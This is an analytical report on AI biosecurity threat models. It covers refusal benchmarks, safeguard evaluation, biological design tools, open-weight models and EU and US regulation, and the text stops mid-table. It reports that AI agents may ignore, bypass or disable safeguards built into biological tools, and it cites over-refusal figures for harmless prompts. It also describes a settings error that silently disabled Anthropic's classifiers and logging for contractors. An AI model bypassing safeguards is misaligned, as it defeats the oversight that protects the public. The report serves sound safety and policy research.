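| Safeguards should change over time | 4. Specify how requirements become stricter as the model's help increases within a capability tier. 5. Report how new findings lead to reassessment and updates. |
| Legitimate science should continue | 6. Introduce trusted access for vetted researchers as models become more capable. 7. Add other oversight wherever those researchers get looser restrictions. |

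The third recommendation is needed because companies now sell the same model with different protections. Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same model, so a single safeguard score would be wrong for at least one group of users.

The fourth addresses a weakness of broad thresholds. Anthropic has applied its known-weapon protections to models ranging from Claude Opus 4, which it couldn't rule out as dangerous, to the far more capable Mythos 5.2. All of them fall short of CB-2, but a safeguard that was good enough for Opus 4 may not be enough for Mythos 5.2.

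Most current evaluations test safeguards on the model itself and largely leave out access controls and monitoring after release. GovAI therefore lists questions for evaluators to ask about the whole set of protections, and sketches how they could combine the answers into "safeguard levels". A level would indicate which threat actors a deployment is protected against, which is more useful than calling it "safe". For example, a chatbot might be adequately protected against a novice but not against a state programme.

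The sketch is preliminary, and much depends on how evaluators combine the results. A strong classifier can partly make up for weak monitoring of the same users, but not for a route that bypasses the classifier, so the weakest route should limit the level a deployment can receive.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, proposes a minimum standard separate from GovAI's. Its test results show that safeguards vary greatly between companies and types of risk.

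### What models refuse

Biology already has a shared benchmark, described in *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026). Fifteen experts with PhDs wrote its 542 prompts, each of which went through three rounds of review and needed consensus approval. The researchers, most of them at SecureBio, sorted the prompts by who should get an answer.

| Set | Prompts | Who should get an answer |
|---|---|---|
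| Catastrophe avoidance | 249 | Nobody, except specially vetted biosecurity researchers |
| Dual-use research of concern | 149 | Verified researchers |
| Related biology | 144 | Everyone |

A model for the general public should refuse the first two sets and answer the third. The third includes harmless questions about risky subjects, so a model that reacts only to alarming words will do badly. The prompts also vary in tone, in length and in how skilled the user seems.

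SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* gives results for 52 models from ten major developers, some dating back to 2022. Refusal rates on the high-risk prompts ranged from under 10% to almost 100%. Many of the models that rarely refused were older or smaller. Those that refused most often were a few highly capable closed models, whose weights the developers keep private. No open-weight model refused even half of the high-risk prompts.

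Models differed much less on harmless prompts. Almost every model answered nearly all of them, and the lowest score was 75%. The harmless prompts that cautious models refused were usually close to a dangerous subject. SecureBio concludes that developers can reduce these errors by better defining the boundary between harmless and dangerous requests, and that a model can become safer without refusing much more legitimate science.

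In the three months when the researchers were finishing the study, one model's refusals of high-risk prompts rose by almost 30%, without the model doing worse on harmless ones. Two other models became less strict, and a fourth hardly changed. A developer that tests its safeguards only at launch could miss a change of that size a few weeks later.

A newer result shows why GovAI wants scores broken down by type of risk. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam refused 64.6% of the high-risk prompts, the second-highest score among 13 models. A model that refused every prompt in the most dangerous set and answered every dual-use one would score 249 out of 398, or about 63%, and would be nearly right for verified researchers. A model that refused 63% of each set would get the same overall score but would be wrong for everyone.

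The safeguards seem to hinder harmless users only slightly. Beam answered 97.2% of the harmless prompts as expected, and the other models scored between 97.7% and 100%. With 144 prompts, the gap between Beam and the next model is less than one prompt. However, BioTIER counts refusing a dual-use question as correct for general users, even if a virologist needs the answer for ordinary work. A near-perfect score therefore shows that students and patients get answers, but gives little information about how much the safeguards hinder professional biologists without trusted access.

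Averaging can also hide failures. The *Beam Model Technical Report* explains that evaluators try each prompt three times and average the results. A model that refuses twice and answers once scores 67% on that prompt, even though it has given the answer. Developers could also report how many prompts their model refused every time.

BioTIER mostly measures how models respond to direct requests. SecureBio still plans to test jailbreak resistance, prompts in other languages and answer quality. A high score is therefore evidence that a model would turn away an unsophisticated user, but not a persistent or skilled one. The score also applies only to the version that evaluators tested, and a company may offer the model in other ways.

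### Eleven months without classifiers

In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that conversations on its human-feedback platforms had bypassed its biological classifiers from their introduction in May 2025 until April 2026. Like other developers, Anthropic uses human feedback to improve its models, and outside vendors supply many of the people who give it. Testing the company's public products would not have revealed the failure.

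Roughly 50,000 people had access, and they generated about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web. Most of them could hold open-ended conversations rather than only rate a fixed set of answers. A setting meant only for internal use had turned off the blocking, as well as the logging that would have flagged suspicious exchanges for review. This one setting disabled both safeguards, whereas the Frontier Model Forum recommends combining safeguards that are unlikely to fail for the same reason.

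The gap weakened Anthropic's assumptions about access in the known-weapon scenario. In the variants it published in February, an attacker had to get past the classifiers, misuse a trusted account or obtain stolen weights. A contractor did not have to do any of these, and in its February report Anthropic "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". Anthropic had left vendors to vet the contractors, and later found that many vendors could not have screened out even the attackers in its known-weapon scenario.

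An attacker on these platforms would also have had time to get the sustained help that Anthropic's scenario assumes. The contractors averaged about 2,700 exchanges each, and the gap lasted eleven months.

To look for misuse, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people wrote on the platforms during that period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with potential dual uses but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

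This is good evidence against widespread misuse, but weaker evidence against a single careful attacker. Red-teamers are supposed to ask dangerous questions, so an attacker among them would be especially hard to recognise. If one in ten of the 378 red-teaming transcripts had been a real attempt, a random sample of 30 would have had about a 4% chance of missing them all. The review's reliability also depends on how often Sonnet 5 overlooks harmful content. Short conversations are reassuring only if attackers need sustained help, an assumption thezvi disputes.

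Anthropic now rates the risk its models posed in February as low instead of very low. The earlier rating relied partly on the classifiers, so if tens of thousands of people could use the models without them, it was too favourable even without evidence of an attack. Anthropic currently rates biological risk as low but not negligible, which thezvi considers reasonable for now.

Anthropic also concluded that it was now more likely to have similar undiscovered problems. thezvi thinks it is right to worry about this, partly because such mistakes can last so long and affect so many conversations. A second incident on the same platforms supports the concern. In April 2026, Anthropic confirmed that a few contractors had gained access to models they weren't assigned to use. They had this access for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most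 capable models, without blocking classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned from an outside tip rather than its own monitoring.

GovAI's third recommendation would catch a gap like this only if the developer remembered to include the contractor platforms. It would be safer to start from a list of every system that can send a request to the model, whether or not the company thinks of it as a product. The developer could then regularly use each system to send a harmless message that the classifier is supposed to flag, and check that it does. This would show whether the classifier was switched on, though not how good it is.

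### When the user is a trained scientist

Classifiers can also leave part of a threat model uncovered even when they work as intended. Anthropic's September threat report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), describes five cases in which working scientists used Claude for research that could have supported weapons development. Three cases involved viruses, and two involved compounds that don't spread from person to person.

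| Research | What the classifiers did | How Claude helped |
|---|---|---|
| A project that could make a virus more harmful | Blocked work on a funding application | Later edited research documents |
| A study of a virus with pandemic potential | Kept the researcher on Anthropic's weakest models | Gave mostly clerical help with planning and analysis, over several weeks |
| A study of a group of dangerous viruses, with a stated aim of weakening one | Allowed the work | Drafted a complete funding application in about an hour |
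| Two projects on compounds with both medical and harmful potential | Allowed most of the work, by design | Helped with computational research and, in one case, progress reports |

The classifiers' performance in the first two cases is fairly encouraging. They blocked the subjects they were built to block, and in the second case the researcher had to settle for models that could offer only limited help. But the blocks didn't end the first project. The platform researchers used to reach Claude began sending sensitive requests to other companies' models, and its operator regained access to Claude within days of being banned.

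The other three cases reveal more about the threat model. Anthropic had designed its classifier to keep novices from learning how to make known weapons. The scientists in the last two cases were not novices and were working on new compounds, so the classifier mostly let them continue. A developer that judged its safeguards only against the known-weapon scenario could count this as a success.

Anthropic could not determine what the scientists intended and does not claim that they meant harm. The same findings can help someone develop a treatment or a weapon, and even the researchers may not know the purpose of their work. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet weapons programme where most of the thousands of scientists believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

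Some details looked suspicious. The users had hidden their location to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions, one project had links to a military research institute, and one researcher asked Claude to keep the descriptions in progress reports vague. In an interview for *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026), Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, explained why these details don't settle whether the work was for weapons. Armed forces also study diseases that threaten their own troops, and scientists may hide their location either to keep a weapons programme secret or because they want the best tools for their careers.

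Koblentz said he would need to know much more, including what the researchers had published, who funded them and whether their country had an active weapons programme. Most of that information is outside the conversation, so even a perfect text classifier could not recover it. Another expert told Gounder that the cases were consistent with legitimate scientists seeking help that colleagues in the United States and Europe already had.

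The cases also can't show how common this kind of use is, because Anthropic chose them for being notable rather than typical. In 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. None of the five cases involved its Fable or Mythos models, so the cases don't test its strictest safeguards.

### What this means for threat models built around novices

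The selection of the September cases favours trained users, because a scientist who sends thousands of messages leaves investigators far more evidence than a novice whom a classifier stops at the first question. The cases therefore don't show that novices are harmless. Removing the known-weapon scenario because no novice appeared in the report would be a mistake, especially since the classifiers seem to work best in that scenario.

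The cases show that a classifier can't be based on the scenario alone. The scenario describes an attacker who lacks knowledge, needs prolonged help and wants a known weapon. In the third case, a user needed only an hour with Claude Opus 5 to produce the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plan for a project at a high-containment laboratory. The model may have done nothing a trained scientist couldn't do, but it saved a great deal of time. Safeguards designed mainly to detect months of dependence on a model would miss this kind of use.

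A classifier that looks for obvious signs of harm tends to catch the least capable people. Anthropic points out that people who openly state a malicious aim are often not very sophisticated. More capable users can ask questions that look harmless individually and are worrying only in context.

Monitoring can supply some of that context if the developer can see it. The platform in the first case reached Claude partly through a service for customers whose conversations Anthropic did not keep. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Anthropic began a public beta of its system for monitoring data in such customers' own clouds. The system looks for misuse spread across many requests, but someone still has to decide what a suspicious pattern means.

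Anthropic concludes from these cases that trusted access is the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities, with classifiers still applied to the most dangerous content. The argument is strong where it concerns classifiers, since nobody could determine the scientists' intent from their requests alone.

Intent can't be determined, so trusted access relies on identity and institution, which are easier to check. But the scientists in these cases appear to have had expertise and, in several cases, institutional backing. Anthropic would probably turn them away because of where they worked, without knowing whether they meant harm. A scientist with the same research plan at an approved university might be given access, and much of the burden would fall on legitimate researchers in excluded countries.

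## Which scenarios lie beyond one developer's control?

A scientist whom Anthropic turns away can use another company's model, download one that nobody monitors, or work with a specialised biological tool. A government can also build its own models. Anthropic's safeguards don't prevent any of this, even if they work well on Claude.

A company that models threats usually assumes it can test and change the system an attacker would use, and monitor how people use it. This assumption holds for a chatbot on the company's own servers. It holds only partly when the chatbot helps with just one part of a project, and not at all when the attacker never uses the company's product. Harvard's Belfer Center traces the risk to a combination of advanced AI models, biological datasets and biotechnology manufacturing, each of which is useful on its own. An AI company usually controls only its own models.

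### Biological tools

Halstead argues in *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* that some of these tools could advance the scientific frontier instead of lowering skill barriers, and that they will probably need a different policy response from chatbots.

Researchers have already used two models trained on DNA, Evo and Evo 2, to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*). Sixteen of the resulting viruses worked in the laboratory. But other research found that working designs from Evo 2 stayed close to known sequences. No published study has shown AI designing a new human pathogen from start to finish, so the scenario in which a tool enables an unprecedented weapon is still a forecast.

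Chatbot safeguards are poorly suited to AI-enabled biological tools. In the RAND Europe presentation *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*, Zakaria (2026) notes that existing frameworks rely on content filters and refusals. But a design tool may take in one sequence and return another, with no conversation in which a user might reveal their purpose. Many tools also need only modest computing power and public data, so export controls on advanced chips would not restrict them.

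RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, built a Global Risk Index to find out which AI biological tools deserve the most attention. They defined eight categories, including protein engineering, vaccine design and automated experiments. They found more than 1,100 tools from 76 countries and chose 57 of the most advanced to assess. Each tool received a combined score for its potentially dangerous abilities, its maturity and its availability. The table shows the results, which also appear in RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*.

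| Rating | Tools | Share | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | 23% | Action recommended |
| Amber | 15 | 26% | Consider action case by case |
| Neither | 29 | 51% | No immediate action |

Eight of the 13 Red tools were fully open source. Chan and colleagues report no correlation in the index between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to get. A correlation would be expected if developers generally restricted the riskiest tools more, although 57 tools are too few to rule out a weak one. In a separate survey cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, only 3% of 375 biological tools had any safeguards.

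A Red rating means that a tool needs a closer look. It doesn't show that anyone could use the tool to make a weapon, because the index involved no trials with people. The index also dates quickly, since most of the 57 tools were less than 18 months old when the researchers assessed them. RAND is therefore developing an observatory that will track new tools continuously and provide summaries to the public and details to trusted governments. It also plans a calculator that developers can use to estimate their own tool's risk.

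Restricting a tool can be hard even for a large company. *Deterrence by Resilience*, an August 2026 Harvard report by Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, describes how Google DeepMind limited access to AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules. Prominent scientists objected in an open letter, and within six months the company released the code and weights. Their objection was fair, because researchers can't check or build on a tool they can't inspect.

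Removing dangerous data before training has limits too. Evo 2's developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, but other researchers restored some of the missing ability by training the model further. The recovered ability was modest, so the filtering still made misuse harder. The biosecurity organisation NTI proposes managed access, in which developers sort tools by risk, give different users different levels of access and verify that users are legitimate. This could work for new tools, but it comes too late for tools people have already copied.

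### If a tool can do this, then what?

RAND's if-then framework is meant to settle the response before a tool becomes dangerous. In *Risk Thresholds and Policy Responses for AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Lee, 2026), Lee and five co-authors examine the hazardous abilities such tools might have and the thresholds at which these create risk, then match the abilities to policy responses, including preparations policymakers can make in advance. They argue that no existing mechanism ties guardrails to specific advances in these tools, and that current governance can't respond in near real time.

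The framework resembles the capability thresholds of AI companies, which commit each company only for its own models. A threshold in public policy could apply to a tool from any laboratory, including one that has never written a safety framework.

Timing a response is harder for an open-source tool than for a chatbot. A company can tighten a chatbot's filters after a worrying test, but nobody can withdraw an open-source tool from everyone who has downloaded it. The "if" therefore has to be something officials can detect before release, and ideally before training. One early sign could be a new dataset that could teach a model a hazardous skill, since officials can then start testing new tools for that skill.

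Someone also has to run the tests and enforce the response. A university group with a small grant may be able to do neither, and a government can bind only the developers in its jurisdiction. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) argues that voluntary safeguards are not enough and that governments need clear triggers for action before a crisis. Triggers would be most useful if several countries adopted the same ones, because the 57 tools in the index came from 24 countries.

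### Agents that operate the tools

To use a biological tool, someone has to choose the right one, prepare its inputs, write code and interpret the output. An AI agent can do some of this work. In its July 2026 brief, the Frontier Model Forum describes risks that evaluators may miss when they test an agent and a tool separately. A novice who can't use the tool unaided might be able to use it with the agent's help, and so do things that neither the tool nor the agent would make possible alone, even if the agent lacks the tool's scientific ability.

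Combining AI agents with tools can weaken the tools' own protections. The Frontier Model Forum cites experiments suggesting that agents may ignore, bypass or disable safeguards built into individual tools. It also expects agents to get better at approximating restricted tools from published papers and open-source software. If so, a tool developer could vet every user carefully and still fail to restrict access to the tool's capabilities.

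There is some evidence that agents can also help with physical work. In ABC-Bench, a set of tests described by Chan and colleagues, every agent beat the median expert on tasks that included laboratory automation. In three follow-up experiments, code written by OpenAI's o4-mini-high directed a robot to assemble DNA correctly. Chatbots often misled novices on DNA assembly in Hong and colleagues' trial. A robot that follows correct code avoids some of the errors an unpractised person would make, although the person still needs access to the robot.

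AI companies therefore have to monitor more than conversations, because signs of misuse may be spread across an agent's tool use, the code it runs and the data it opens. The Frontier Model Forum suggests extra authorisation, detailed logs and human review for riskier work, and says companies could give defensive projects access first. It also recommends evaluating agents and tools together.

Even then, no company sees all the activity. The agent's developer may see a request, the tool's developer a single calculation, and an automated laboratory an order for an experiment, and each could look harmless on its own. The Forum concludes that no single organisation can manage these risks, and calls for shared standards and better exchange of information. It doesn't say who should combine the information. An organisation doing so would need access to several companies' records and legal authority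 to use them.

The Forum also raises the possibility that AI agents will carry out more of a harmful project with little human involvement. Most biosecurity threat models assume that a person, group or state directs the work. That assumption still seems reasonable for setting priorities, but a developer whose agents can run long projects unsupervised should state it openly and test it.

### Open-weight models

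Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, point out that nobody can recall such a model after release, and that further training or jailbreaks can defeat its built-in safeguards. Open weights also have benefits, since researchers can study and adapt the model freely.

In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues wrote that open-weight models were rapidly closing the performance gap with closed ones. They were judging performance in general, and the gap in biology could be different.

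The sooner an equally able open model appears, the less one company's safeguards can lower total risk. Suppose unrestricted access to some ability adds 12 units of risk a year, and the first models with that ability are closed and have perfect safeguards. Those safeguards prevent 3 units of risk if an equally able open model appears three months later, and 12 if it takes a year. After that, they prevent nothing at that level of ability, because attackers can use the open model.

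The safeguards are still worth having because each new closed model can start another period of protection, which keeps attackers who rely on open models behind the frontier. Governments can use that time to prepare. The benefit is greatest when only the newest models are dangerous, as in the novel-weapon threat model, and smallest when an older model already gives an attacker enough help.

In the known-weapon scenario, Anthropic was already worried about Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Open-weight models have had more than a year and a half to catch up with Opus 4, and none of those in SecureBio's study refused even half of the high-risk prompts. If the best open-weight models now match Opus 4 in biology, a novice can get the kind of help that worried Anthropic without using Claude. Anthropic's safeguards may therefore now do much less to lower total risk in this scenario, even though it is the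 one they fit best.

Neither of Anthropic's two risk measures fully captures this problem. Marginal risk falls as open models improve, because a new Claude model adds less to what attackers already have. Absolute risk assumes every developer has practices like Anthropic's, but the developer of an open-weight model can't run classifiers on copies it doesn't host. Anthropic could address this by running its biological evaluations on the best open-weight model whenever it assesses a new Claude model. Readers could then see how much of the danger Anthropic's safeguards still cover.

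### State programmes

A state may have expert teams, purpose-built laboratories and unpublished research, so a lack of information rarely holds back its biological weapons programme. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues think the important question is whether biological tools raise the limit of what such a programme can achieve. States that could make biological weapons have mostly chosen not to use them, partly because they fear condemnation and the disease spreading back to their own people. If AI made such weapons easier to control or harder to trace, that restraint could weaken.

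Chan and colleagues suggest that states may get less relative uplift than other actors because they start from a higher level, but that even modest improvements could matter more in absolute terms. An uplift trial would measure a larger gain for a beginner who goes from hopeless to mediocre than for a weapons team that becomes slightly faster, even though the team's gain could be more dangerous.

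An AI company can make it harder for a state to use its models by protecting the weights, enforcing regional restrictions and banning suspicious accounts. But it can't stop a government from using domestic alternatives, and strong ones exist for ordinary research. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues give the example of the Chinese company BioMap, whose protein model has 100 billion parameters and reportedly rivals leading US systems on one kind of prediction.

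A company also can't easily check its assumptions about secret programmes. It may not know which specialists they lack or how far they have got, whereas intelligence agencies might. Accidents in these programmes can also cause deaths. In 1979, an accidental release of anthrax from a Soviet military facility at Sverdlovsk killed at least 64 people.

### Screening, detection and deterrence

In January 2026, the Harvard team collected more than forty worst-case scenarios from scientists, security officials and biosecurity specialists. The team assessed a shortlist for probability by 2030 and for human, economic, environmental, political and geopolitical impact. It developed three scenarios in more detail, involving small non-state actors, a state, and an attack on agriculture. A developer that considers only human pandemics would miss the agricultural attack, which would mainly affect food supplies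 and trade.

The measures outside AI help with different actors to different degrees.

| Measure | Individuals and small groups | State programmes |
|---|---|---|
| DNA synthesis screening | Can stop an attempt before anything physical exists | Weak, because states can avoid commercial suppliers |
| Early detection | Limits spread | Limits spread and makes an attack less useful |
| Attribution | May not deter someone who expects to be caught | Raises the expected cost of an attack |
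| Vaccines, treatments and protective equipment | Reduce deaths | Reduce deaths and the attacker's likely gain |

DNA synthesis screening works at the point where a digital design becomes a physical molecule. Most prominent suppliers already follow voluntary standards. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want the law to require checks on customers and sequences, including identity checks for buyers of desktop machines that make DNA. They also want screening to consider what a sequence does, because a list of known threats may not include a new design. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* makes a similar criticism of fixed lists. In recent tests cited by the Frontier Model Forum, upgraded screening could catch some sequences that AI had reworked, so developers of screening software will have to keep updating it.

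Detection covers cases that screening misses, along with accidents and natural outbreaks. The Harvard team proposes a nationwide US system that monitors wastewater and reads all the genetic material in a sample instead of searching only for listed pathogens. Laws would set standards for coverage and speed. Because public health funding tends to arrive after an outbreak has become obvious, a dedicated fund would pay for the system over several years and release emergency money automatically.

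Attribution means working out whether an outbreak is natural, accidental or deliberate, and where it came from. The United States has a research programme, FELIX, for finding signs of genetic engineering. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend turning it into a permanent service with a reference library of the traces that different laboratories leave.

Together, these measures make up what they call "deterrence by resilience". Traditional deterrence relies on denying an enemy a weapon or threatening retaliation. Both are difficult in biology, where the materials have many legitimate uses and the attacker may be unknown. Resilience reduces what an attack can achieve. In simplified form, an attack is attractive when:

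p × G > q × C

- p is the chance that it achieves its aim.
- G is what the attacker would gain.
- q is the chance that someone identifies the attacker.
- C is what the attacker would then lose.

Detection and treatment lower p and G, while attribution raises q. The argument is strongest for a state that weighs gains against losses. It is weaker for someone who wants to kill as many people as possible and doesn't care about the consequences, because even a much less successful attack might seem worthwhile. But the same measures would still save lives if deterrence failed.

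### Should these measures come first?

Some of these arguments suggest that governments should put resilience ahead of restrictions on AI models. Detection, vaccines and treatments help against any attacker, whichever AI model they use, if any, and don't stop a virologist from asking Claude a question. Open-weight models strengthen the case because they shorten the time for which restrictions provide protection. Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development*, also argue that researchers have done a great deal to evaluate AI models and tools, while practical steps to reduce the risk remain underdeveloped. Lloyd (2026), in *Biosecurity for the Age of AI*, argues more mildly that AI's potential to improve biosecurity deserves at least as much attention as its threats.

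The main reply is that resilience measures take effect late. COVID-19 vaccines were developed faster than any before them, yet the pandemic caused at least 7 million reported deaths. Preventing even one such event could be worth a great deal of inconvenience. Monitoring networks and vaccine factories also take years to build, whereas a company can add a classifier before its next release.

RAND's August 2026 report on AI-enabled biological weapons recommends nine measures that cover access to information, access to materials, detection of misuse and deterrence. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, told Axios that the threat calls for "this layered system of mutually reinforcing approaches" (Owens, 2026, *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*). Guerra also said that AI had not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology. If she is right, restrictions can still delay some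 abilities, even if they come too late for others. Limits on tools and data could slow medical research, so Guerra proposes restricting only the most sensitive datasets and giving legitimate scientists access.

The Harvard team is sceptical that global guardrails will work well, but it too recommends safeguards alongside resilience, including mandatory testing of advanced models before release and monitoring for misuse afterwards. The experts surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute also expected that protecting models and mandating DNA screening would together greatly reduce risk, although their answers don't separate the two effects.

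The reply is a persuasive argument for keeping model restrictions, but it doesn't justify spending most public money on them. Companies can pay for their own classifiers, but they have little reason to pay for wastewater monitoring because the harm from an attack would fall mainly on the public. Governments should therefore prioritize resilience in their budgets while requiring developers to maintain safeguards. Governments also need to start early, because open-weight models may catch up with today's closed models before a national monitoring system is ready.

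## Who sets and checks threat models from outside?

A government that requires developers to maintain safeguards has to decide which attackers and harms those safeguards should address. It can write a threat model itself, require each developer to write one, or require developers to publish whatever they have chosen to write. The European Union has taken the second approach, and California's is closer to the third. Congress had not passed a comparable law by early December 2026.

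### The EU's code of practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that offer the most capable general-purpose models. A company can meet these duties by following a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*.

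The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code on severe risks, requires signatories to develop scenarios for each risk, then model the pathways by which it could lead to harm. This is in effect threat modelling, but the drafters called it "risk modelling" because "threat modelling" has a specific meaning in cybersecurity. People often use the terms interchangeably.

Every signatory must assess a short list of risks that includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear ones. The definition of these risks covers both lower barriers for malicious actors and greater impact, so it includes scenarios involving known weapons and novel ones. It also covers accidents, so signatories can't consider only people who mean harm.

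The code then requires the signatory to estimate the probability and severity of each risk, either in words, such as "moderate", or in numbers. The signatory must also set measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and estimate when it will have a model that passes the highest tier any of its models has reached.

The scenario also affects testing, because evaluators must be at least as good at getting results out of the model as the scenario's attackers would be. A company whose scenarios contain only novices would therefore have less reason to test what a well-funded team could do. The company must also describe the foreseeable conditions under which its case for releasing the model would no longer hold. Anthropic's list of developments that would make it reconsider its known-weapon scenario comes close to meeting this requirement.

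The chapter is too vague about scenarios, requiring signatories to develop only an "appropriate" number in "appropriate" detail. It is much more exact about model theft, for which companies must consider outside attackers comparable to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the operation. It has no such reference attacker for biology, so one signatory could assume a science graduate with a few months and another a trained virologist with a laboratory, which would make their conclusions hard to compare. The Commission could fix this by specifying the skill, money and time available to a few attackers, without describing what they would do.

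Someone also has to judge whether a threat model is sound. When the code appeared, the independent experts who chaired the drafting called for the safety unit of the AI Office, which oversees these rules, to grow to 100 staff. They also warned that nobody at the office was assigned to track the frontier of AI development. Without that work, the office might accept a threat model that meets every formal requirement but underestimates what current models can do. The European Commission also has a taskforce of signatories, chaired by the AI Office, to help companies apply the code consistently. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

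### California and Congress

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a milder successor to SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024. An analysis for the California State Assembly described SB 53's approach as "very light-touch" and focused on transparency.

Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025) lists four main duties for certain developers:

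- publish a safety framework
- publish a report before offering a new frontier model to others
- send catastrophic-risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services
- report critical safety incidents

The law also aims to make developers more transparent about how they define and assess risk thresholds, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It therefore requires disclosure, including about thresholds, but developers don't have to write the scenarios that would justify those thresholds. According to the bill's digest, available from CalMatters, the Office of Emergency Services receives summaries of assessments of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models. These summaries therefore need not cover an outside attacker who uses a public chatbot.

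Under SB 53, a developer can be fined up to $1 million for violating its own framework, but *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that it remains unclear what counts as a violation. If the law punishes broken promises but doesn't set their content, a developer is safest when it promises little. A company can also separate its legal promises from its voluntary ones. Anthropic, for example, handles SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk in a separate compliance document, which Stelling and colleagues judged less comprehensive than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy.

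Congress was considering three major AI proposals in early December 2026. According to *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December article in Transformer, all three include a regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of evaluations, and power to block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would make developers obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, while the revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. To use such powers well in biology, a regulator would need to know which attackers a model could help and how, so it would have to write its own threat model or rely on the developer's.

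Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework*, a policy proposal from June 2026, would require large developers to publish a risk report at least every six months. Each report would name the threat models the developer tracks and explain which model abilities and safeguards are relevant to each. The developer would also have to engage an independent evaluator regularly. Anthropic worries that developers would choose lenient evaluators, so it suggests that a government agency could rate the evaluators and assign the best ones at random.

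| | Threat model | Threshold | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code, for signatories | Required | Required, and must be measurable | Full report to the AI Office, with a public summary where necessary |
| California's SB 53 | Not required | Developer explains its own | Public framework and release reports, with risk summaries for the state |
| Anthropic's proposal | Required in risk reports | Not specified | Public reports, with unredacted versions for evaluators |

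Anthropic's proposal would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. These thresholds would spare small companies a heavy burden but also exclude most makers of specialised biological tools.

### What public bodies can add

Federal officials in the United States currently review models through voluntary consultations with developers, according to *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026). Bettelheim and Owens identify the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that helps set national standards, as an organization that could run a stronger system. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, told them the public needs to know that the most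 powerful models get a national security review.

The UK AI Security Institute has no regulations to enforce, but the chairs of the EU code held it up as an example because it had recruited leading technical experts. It did so with its own headhunters, a fast hiring process and salaries that were unusually high for government. A body like this can test models and advise developers, but it depends on their cooperation. The EU has legal powers but, at least in 2025, had too few specialists.

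Public bodies could be especially useful for checking assumptions about attackers, because security agencies may have evidence that isn't public. A government tester with that evidence could tell a developer to assume a more skilled attacker or a longer project without revealing why. The EU code similarly lets companies use proxy evaluations in testing in place of classified material.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews evidence for policymakers but doesn't approve models or companies' threat models. Such a review can reveal risks that no single company addresses, such as the lack of safeguards on most biological tools.

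Surveys are another outside check on how developers rank scenarios. The Institute for Security and Technology surveyed more than 100 national security experts, and Bettelheim and Owens report that 70% thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or would within two to three years. The experts were most worried about less-skilled actors and states gaining access to such weapons, and more worried about pandemics than chemical attacks. This supports Anthropic's decision to rank pandemic agents first, but only modestly, since the experts and Anthropic may have relied on the same studies.

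### How outsiders grade the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded the safety frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices in the group would have scored 54%.

The grade for risk modelling, their term for threat modelling, combines three scores:

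Risk modelling = 0.4P + 0.4M + 0.2V

- P is whether the company has risk models for every type of risk it covers and publishes them, with dangerous details removed.
- M is the quality of the method. Most of this score depends on how precisely the company defines its method. The rest depends on whether it uses red-team findings to update its models and gives priority to the most severe and probable risks.
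- V is whether independent experts validate the models.

The table gives the results for six of the companies.

| Company | P | M | V | Risk modelling | Overall framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
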